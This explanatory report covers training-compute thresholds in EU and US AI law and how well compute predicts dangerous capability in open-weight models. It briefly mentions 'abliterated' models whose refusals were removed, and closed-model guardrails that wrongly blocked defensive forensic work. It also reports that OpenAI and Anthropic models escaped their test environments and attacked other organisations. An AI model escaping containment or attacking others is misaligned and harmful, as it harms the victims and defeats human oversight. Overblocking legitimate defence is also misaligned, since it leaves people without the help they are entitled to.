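# Compute Thresholds in AI Law and Dangerous Capability in Open-Weight Models

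## What a compute threshold is and what releasing weights changes

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training computation above which a law presumes that an AI model carries risk or imposes duties on its developer. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 arithmetic operations, and American rules have used 10^26. A developer can check whether a model exceeds the threshold with a short calculation. Many capable models are now available as files that anyone can download, run and retrain. Whether the compute used in the original training can still identify the dangerous ones depends on what that figure measures and what people can do with the files.

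### Training compute and how to estimate it

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication or one addition. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, stress that the count is a total, not a speed. Their example is the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations, so developers run thousands of chips at once.

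There are two usual ways to arrive at the total. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, call them hardware-based and parameter-based. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they reached in practice. The parameter-based method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

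training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a unit of text, typically a word or part of a word. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes a prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula ignores some smaller computations but is accurate enough for a threshold that is itself a round number.

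One adjustment matters a great deal. Many large models are mixtures of experts: they contain many specialised sub-networks and run only a few of them for each token. Only the parameters that run, the active ones, belong in the formula. Mistral Large 4, a model that the French company Mistral previewed in October 2026, is built this way. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it has 128 experts, of which four run at each step together with one shared expert. Mistral gave its size at launch as one trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. The number of tokens at which such a model reaches 10^25 FLOP follows directly:

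10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

Using all one trillion parameters by mistake would give 1.7 trillion tokens, which is too low by a factor of twenty. Mistral's current model page (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters, which moves the crossing point to about 32 trillion tokens. The crossing point varies widely among open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists 104 billion active parameters for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 18 billion for GLM-5.3-Flash, from Z.ai. Kimi K3 would cross at about 16 trillion tokens and GLM-5.3-Flash at about 93 trillion.

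The 34 trillion figure is a hypothetical amount of data that would bring Mistral Large 4 to the threshold. Unless Mistral has disclosed how much data it used, an outsider cannot use the formula to tell whether the model crossed it. The hardware allows a rough estimate. Gerke's *Large 4* reports that, by Mistral's own account, the company trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, a round figure well below its rated peak, the cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about a month. Mistral therefore had the means to cross the threshold, but an outsider would need to know how long the training run lasted to tell whether it did. Mistral's documents do not state how the model is classified under the AI Act, as news.at noted.

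The two methods can also differ in what they count as training. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of data, then put it through shorter stages that shape its behaviour and skills. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because the later stages usually added only about 1 percent to total compute. A recital of the AI Act instead includes every activity meant to improve the model before deployment. This choice made little difference when the later stages were small, but it may matter more for a model like Mistral Large 4, whose developers credit much of its ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, they built a system that can generate hundreds of thousands of isolated practice environments for that stage.

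### Why lawmakers chose compute, and how it can go wrong

Compute is attractive as a threshold mainly because it lets a regulator learn of a model before anyone can use it. A developer has to plan its chips and data before a large run begins, so it can estimate the total compute in advance at little cost. A large run is also hard to hide because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Heim and Koessler note that the firms supplying those chips could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small developers.

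A compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to danger. Researchers have observed that models trained with more compute tend to make smaller prediction errors, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and some capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, help attackers as well as defenders. Heim and Koessler add that a developer who trains with less compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, so evading the threshold also lowers the risk. This argument holds for a given training method, but they acknowledge that it weakens as methods improve and the same capability requires less compute.

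Regulators therefore use compute as a proxy for dangerous capability, which is harder to measure. A model below the threshold may still be dangerous, perhaps because its developer used an efficient method or concentrated on a risky skill, and a model above it may be harmless because its developer used the compute badly or on abilities that threaten no one. Lowering the threshold misses fewer dangerous models but burdens more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should work as an initial filter to determine who must notify the authorities and test a model, and that the safeguards a model needs should depend on the test results.

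Missing a dangerous model can do more harm than regulating a harmless one. If a law covers a harmless model, the developer pays for some paperwork and testing, and regulators can lift any precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If a law misses a dangerous model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can still restrict or withdraw it once the danger is discovered. If the model's weights are already public, the developer can no longer do either.

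### What release changes

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) distinguishes this from fully open-source software and from access through an API. An API is an interface that lets users send requests to a model on someone else's computers without holding a copy of it.

Mistral Large 4 went from API access to open weights within a month. When the preview opened on 6 October 2026, Journal du Net reported that Mistral would monitor access, automatically block malicious requests, and give selected security firms and state authorities a separate private interface for deeper tests of the model's cyber abilities. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, on 29 October,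 after three more weeks of training. The licence, which restrains only people who respect it, permits further training and commercial use but requires a separate agreement to offer the model to others as a service.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, described this to Journal du Net as an advantage, because it is much harder to cut off access to a model whose weights people have copied all over the internet. He is right that this protects customers who fear losing a supplier, but it also protects customers whom Mistral wants to cut off.

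The developer's monitoring and filters also do not cover downloaded copies of a model. According to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral warned that the protections on its API do not automatically carry over to copies that others host, and that those who run the model must build their own. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case in which Anthropic discovered that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on a system it oversees. The developer of a downloaded model cannot see users' requests and has no accounts to ban.

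A model's training to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that remains when its weights are released. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of such requests, which it says is the highest rate among open models. But anyone who has the weights can remove this safeguard by training the model further or editing the weights. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing. The number of listings doesn't measure use or harm, but it shows that the practice is common.

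Anyone who runs the largest open-weight models must own or rent powerful hardware. The examples in Mistral's documentation run Large 4 on eight data-centre processors. Gomes points out that smaller open-weight models already run on consumer machines.

People who hold the weights can also make the model more capable, or get more out of it, in several ways that bear on the threshold:

- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. It can add a skill as well as remove a refusal, and it usually costs so little next to the original training that the compute total barely moves.
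- Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's ability, while the formula, applied to the new model, leaves out the compute that produced that ability in the first place.
- Inference compute is the computation that a trained model takes to produce its answers, including long reasoning and repeated attempts. Mistral Large 4 has low, medium and high reasoning modes. All three rest on the same weights and the same training compute.
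- A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the means to act in many steps. A simple one lets the model issue a command to a computer, returns the result and asks for the next command.

Customers of closed models can do some of this too. They can write scaffolds and pay for longer reasoning, and several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. But these customers work through the developer's systems, where the developer can monitor use, set limits and later change what it allows.

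### The case for open weights

The same freedom also has beneficial uses, the best documented of which is defence against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators needed to analyse the attackers' methods. According to CBS News, the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified that work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder of Mistral, told Journal du Net that customers complain of having little or no access to closed models for defending themselves. Lample has a commercial interest in making this claim, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

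In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued more generally that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that openness lets outsiders find and fix flaws. Researchers also benefit because they can examine and alter a model's parameters directly instead of only sending it questions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied days later that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. Both sides have commercial interests at stake. One incident shows that defenders sometimes need open models, but it doesn't show whether attackers gain more from them.

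Cost and independence matter more to those who cannot train a large model. Open-weight models tend to be cheaper than closed ones, although Tom's Hardware lists prices from $0.13 to about $2 for a standard test task among the open models alone. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of those have the processors AI needs. For governments and firms elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only kind they can adapt to their own languages and institutions without sending their data abroad. They can also lose access to a foreign supplier's models. According to the Russian report on Mistral's release, the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026, which made a European alternative more attractive.

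Gomes goes further and argues that restricting open weights without providing a supervised alternative would push users towards places where no one is monitoring them. His evidence that people evade controls includes the smuggling of AI chips and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. But the survey covered public chat services, not downloaded models, so it supports his prediction only by analogy. He also concedes that the benefits and dangers of open weights have the same source, since having the weights lets a country do without foreign suppliers and also lets a user bypass the safeguards.

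Whether a compute threshold is a good basis for regulating open-weight models depends on three questions that can be tested separately. Does training compute predict dangerous capability when a model is released? Does it still do so after other people have fine-tuned the model, distilled a stronger one into it, or given it more inference compute and a better scaffold? And can evaluators measure capability well enough for lawmakers to use that measurement instead of compute?

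## Which laws use compute thresholds and what crossing one requires

The EU and several American governments have laws that use training compute thresholds, but the thresholds and the conditions attached to them differ. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10^25 FLOP and apply regardless of the developer's revenue. California's and New York's duties begin at 10^26 FLOP, and most apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer can therefore have heavy duties in Europe and none in the United States for the same open-weight model.

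### Europe's two figures

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act's definition contains no compute threshold, so the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, proposed one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. For example, training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

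This first figure is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't meet the definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a versatile model can meet it with less than 10^23. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind developers or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The second figure, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. The Act presumes that a model whose training took more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026). The amendments that the EU adopted that month left the figure unchanged. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that has them is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security,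 that can spread through the many products built on the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure as having systemic risk.

For the 10^23 figure, a developer counts the operations that directly changed the model's parameters. For 10^25, the European Commission expects the developer to count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer discarded, and the compute behind any existing weights merged into the model.

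Developers do not have to count compute used for safety tests, exploratory research or generating publicly available data toward the total. They also do not have to count the compute used to train a stronger model whose outputs they use for distillation, even if training that model took 10^26 FLOP.

The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin of error, a model estimated at 0.9 × 10^25 could actually exceed the 10^25 threshold, while a model estimated at three times the threshold would still be above it.

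### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model meets or will meet the condition. A developer can know this well before training ends, so the Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main training run, when they allocate their chips. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because later training may raise it above the threshold.

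This early notice is especially useful for open-weight models, but Article 52 doesn't require the developer to wait for an answer before publishing the weights.

The developer can use the notification to contest the classification by showing that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The most direct way is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using benchmark results, performance forecasts and details of its design. The burden of proof lies with the developer, and the European Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, though safeguards can help the developer meet its duties.

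The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the Commission informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can later designate the model on other grounds.

This route fits open-weight models badly because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. The European Commission states that the required level of capability will rise as those models improve. Suppose an open-weight model can break into an ordinary company's network but is a year behind the best closed models. Its developer could truthfully argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models, yet an attacker who downloads it can do the same damage whether or not a better model exists. The Commission could still designate the model for its impact, but it would have to justify the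 designation itself instead of relying on the presumption.

### What developers must do above 10^25

The Act calls the developers or companies that put general-purpose models on the market "providers". Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, all providers have four basic duties: they must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

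Crossing 10^25 brings further duties, which, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* shows, come on top of the basic ones. The European Commission summarises them in its published answers on the guidelines:

- The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm.
- It must assess the systemic risks that the model could create in the EU and reduce them.
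- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and misuse.

These duties last for the model's life, and some are much harder to carry out once the weights are public. A developer that cannot monitor downloaded copies depends on others to report incidents. Security against theft matters during training but loses most of its purpose once the developer publishes the weights. Most of what the Act can achieve for an open-weight model therefore has to happen before publication.

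Open-source models get a narrow exemption. Their providers do not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or information for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends when a model is classified as having systemic risk, so above 10^25 FLOP, providers of open-source models have the same duties as providers of closed ones.

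The European Commission says a model with published weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. A licence fails if it permits only research, requires a further agreement once a product has a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Mistral Large 4 would probably not qualify, even if its compute fell below 10^25, because its licence requires a separate agreement with anyone who offers it as a service.

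### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and require developers to reduce risks. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers technical discussions with developers and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussion isn't enough.

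The first formal step came within the month, when the AI Office sent requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the regulator, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

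The Commission told reporters on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered the use of outside experts to test models and the monitoring of models already on the market. According to Mondaq, the companies asked about copyright had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal discussions.

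In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen, quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

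Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The cases will show how the Commission treats a failure to assess risk. They concern closed models on their developers' own systems, so they won't settle what the Commission expects of a developer that has already released its model's weights.

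### The American laws

The United States had a federal compute threshold for a little over a year. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the Department of Commerce on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights and how they were protected, and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. These models are usually far smaller than language models, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them.

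The order also required companies to report any cluster of connected chips with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, whatever they used it for. Running at full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

The reporting duty had no exception for open-weight models, but the order separately directed the Department of Commerce to study the risks and benefits of releasing them. In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but state law still uses the 10^26 figure.

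California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later training of the model. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a large company can therefore qualify even if its own revenue is low.

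Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model upon release, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Large frontier developers have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by both the scale of the harm and its cause. For example, the harm could be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and the cause could be a model's help in making a biological weapon. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside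 evaluators were involved. A violation can cost them up to $1 million.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers releasing weights. But the security section of a developer's framework applies only to unreleased weights, so the law doesn't treat publishing them as a security failure. A large developer can publish a model it has judged dangerous, as long as it discloses its assessment truthfully and follows its own framework.

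New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators first passed it in June 2025. That version barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it defined the largest developers by their spending on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended law uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and the same $500 million revenue test as California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees large developers, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

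Illinois has its own frontier-model measure, SB 315. The table below omits it because its compute figure, revenue test and start date are unconfirmed.

### One model under each regime

The last column of the table gives the result under each regime for a hypothetical open-weight language model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer has annual revenue of €20 million and publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence.

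| Regime | Compute figure | Who has duties | What follows | Open weights | The 3 × 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Any provider on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Free and open-source models escape the documentation duties | Covered |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption the provider can contest | Any provider on the EU market | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No exemption | Covered unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal |
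| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Companies developing such models | Reports to the federal government | No exemption from reporting | Not covered |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Public information and incident reports; risk framework for large developers | No exemption | Not covered |
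| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Chiefly frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Risk framework and incident reports | No exemption | Not covered |

The model's training compute is three times the EU threshold, so its developer must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties. Neither the open-source licence nor the developer's small revenue exempts it. The maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of the developer's €20 million revenue is only €600,000, so it could be fined up to €15 million, three-quarters of a year's revenue. The Commission could impose less, and a developer this small would have a strong incentive to contest the classification.

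The model was trained with less than a third of the compute needed to reach the threshold in the US laws, so they would not apply even if its developer met the revenue test. The revoked federal order would not have covered the model either, although it would have required a developer with a large enough computing cluster to report its hardware.

If the same small developer trained a second model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, California would treat the company as a frontier developer and require it to publish basic information and report incidents. It would not need a risk framework, because its revenue is too low. A developer with $600 million in revenue would need one for an identical model, even though people who downloaded either model would get the same abilities. A €20 million company probably could not pay for such a run itself, but investors or a government could, and their money would not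 count as the company's revenue.

None of these results depends on what the model can do. California and New York would impose no frontier-model duties on the first model's developer even if the model were unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The EU would impose all of its duties even if the model were weak, until the developer persuaded the Commission to lift them.

### Developers who publish from abroad

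A company can make an open-weight model available to anyone in Europe or the United States just by uploading the files to a public website, without opening an office in either place.

The European Commission treats the first upload of a model to a public repository, for download in the EU, as placing it on the market. The developer who uploads the model, rather than the website that hosts it, is the provider. The EU AI Act applies wherever the developer is located, even if the model is free. However, the model must be supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude some academic or hobby projects. A company that gives away its weights to attract paying customers would struggle to argue that its release isn't commercial.

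A developer outside the EU can avoid the EU's obligations by clearly excluding the EU market when it supplies a model. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission regards that company as the provider, so the regulator can hold it responsible for the product. This doesn't cover people in the EU who download the weights anyway and run them privately, because they put nothing on the market.

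A foreign developer whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold must appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open-source, which gives the Commission a contact there. According to TVN24, Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies were among those that received the August requests, so the Commission is already using its powers beyond Europe and the United States. It is less certain whether the Commission could collect a fine from a company with no staff, customers or assets in the EU. A recall order would apply only to the files that the developer itself controls.

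The American state laws are less explicit about foreign developers. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it trains, regardless of where it is, and its revenue test counts gross revenue, not just sales in California. As first passed, the RAISE Act covered models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York, which is broad enough to include a downloaded copy running there. A state would still have to establish that its courts have jurisdiction over a company whose only link to the state may be a file on someone else's website. The question won't arise for many foreign developers, because their models fall below 10^26 operations or their revenue falls below $500 million.

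## How well training compute predicts dangerous capability

All of these laws assume that compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with harm. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because none of these correlations is perfect and the errors accumulate. For illustration, if each correlation were 0.8 and the errors at each step were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

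### From compute to harm

The step from compute to prediction error has the best evidence. Researchers train a series of models by one method, increase the compute each time, and measure how badly each model predicts text it has not seen before. This measure, called test loss, falls along a smooth curve. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a version of the curve from experiments with Chinchilla, a language model built by the AI company DeepMind:

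test loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.15

Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by about 29 percent, and cutting it by 2 percent takes about 14 percent more compute. The rule applies only to the part of the loss that training can remove, since no model can predict text perfectly.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models, and that some results have been hard to replicate under slightly different assumptions. Small errors in a curve grow with the distance extrapolated, so they matter more to a lawmaker predicting where danger will begin several years from now, across several powers of ten of compute, than to a developer planning its next training run.

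The relationship between prediction error and capability is less regular. Some abilities get worse as models grow, though some of these improved again in still larger models. Others seem to appear suddenly. Heim and Koessler explain that sudden jumps can come from the way people measure success. A mathematical answer is either right or wrong, even if the model's reasoning has been improving steadily. The same could happen with cyberattacks. If a model completes each step of a ten-step attack with a probability of 80 percent, the whole attack succeeds about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Someone who tracked only completed attacks would see a sudden new danger, even though the underlying skill had improved gradually.

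General capability, averaged over many tests, is much easier to predict. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They rated model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about half the marks. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Their average estimate is that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points when the training method stays the same. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60, and GPT-5, set to reason at length, scored 2.65.

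Two models with the same general capability score can differ in the skills an attacker needs. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a test of working out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so they measure offensive skill only indirectly.

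The relation also varies between fields. According to Hooker, performance at generating code follows a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities scale erratically. This suggests that cyber capability may be predictable, because attackers and their tools depend on code. But she notes that specialised code models typically need less compute than general language models, so a single threshold may be too high for them. In biology, the revoked American order's special threshold of 10^23 operations was a poor guide to risk. xTrimoPGLM, a model trained on protein sequences, exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing a greater risk than earlier models.

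Whether a capability leads to harm depends on many factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of malicious users, how well society can withstand attacks, and whether the capability helps defenders more than attackers. A model that finds software flaws could improve security if software companies use it first, or weaken it if they are slow to fix the flaws.

Hooker adds that developers can train two models with the same compute but give only one of them safety training, and the two will pose very different risks. This objection is strong for closed models but much weaker for open-weight ones, because anyone who downloads the safer model can strip out its refusals. Regulators can judge an open-weight model's risk better from its capabilities than from its behavior at release, so the link between compute and capability matters most.

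### A filter or a moving target

Because Heim and Koessler would use compute only as an initial filter, they do not need it to predict risk accurately. They suggest that a crude measure can justify light, reversible duties, but that burdensome or permanent restrictions need a better one. Regulators in other fields already use initial filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in detail only if it does.

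Compute also tracks a developer's ability to pay for the tests. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues against the main alternative, which is to test every new model for dangerous abilities. The cost could ruin many startups, it argues, and thousands of the evaluations would cover models that foreseeably pose no risk. Regulators need some cheap way to choose which models to test, and the article contends that other measures, such as the number of users, predict performance even less well than compute and often become known only after release.

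Hooker mainly objects that the relation between compute and performance changes too quickly for any fixed threshold. She gives three causes. Improving the data, for example by removing duplicates, lets a developer train on less of it. Better training techniques get more from the same model. A new architecture, the basic design of the network, can change how much each unit of compute achieves, as the transformer did for language models after 2017. Her evidence includes a public leaderboard of open models, on which the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. She also cites Meta's Llama 3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than twenty times as many parameters.

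These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they seem, because they compare parameter counts. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10^24. The smaller model still outperformed the larger one with less compute, but the gap in compute was only about fivefold, compared with more than twentyfold in parameters. Both models were also well below 10^25 FLOP, so the example shows that compute ranks ordinary models badly but provides little evidence about the most advanced ones.

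Hooker led the research laboratory at Cohere, which developed two of the small models she praises. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version of her argument written for policymakers, warns that models well below a threshold may come to outperform models above it while facing less scrutiny. A company that builds efficient models gains if lawmakers stop treating size as a sign of importance, but it could also lose because her argument implies that regulators should examine some small models more closely.

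Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which the laws use mainly to trigger reporting and testing. They agree that better methods weaken the relation between compute and capability over time, but they expected any change to be gradual. That expectation has not held up well. Within weeks of their August 2024 revision, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues found that every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They also found that the yearly gain in capability nearly doubled from about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points. Their method for detecting such changes had an average false alarm rate of 38 percent in simulations, so the size and date of the acceleration are uncertain. The switch to reasoning models is clear, however,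 and it moved much of the improvement into stages of training and use that the original scaling laws did not describe.

Part of the dispute comes from not specifying how long a threshold is meant to last. Training compute can be good enough for selecting which models to test in a given year and still be a poor basis for a legal threshold that stays fixed for many years. How long it remains good enough depends on how quickly developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

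### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers call this learning "algorithmic progress" and usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is a factor of three. It covers only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023.

The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues uses the capability scores described above and gives a central estimate of sixfold. Its method rests on one equation:

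capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute adds, and b represents the quality of the training method. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but shared a method. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta and with four models each, and found an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing one by the other gives the yearly reduction in compute:

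e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated yearly reduction was fivefold based on the original LLaMA models, fourfold based on LLaMA 2 and twentyfold based on LLaMA 3.1. Including statistical uncertainty, the full range is a factor of 1 to 50. Most of the spread comes from k. If compute adds little capability, as the LLaMA 3.1 models suggest, better methods must explain more of the observed progress. The researchers distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no firm reason to exclude it. Choosing the models with the best training methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to about ninefold.

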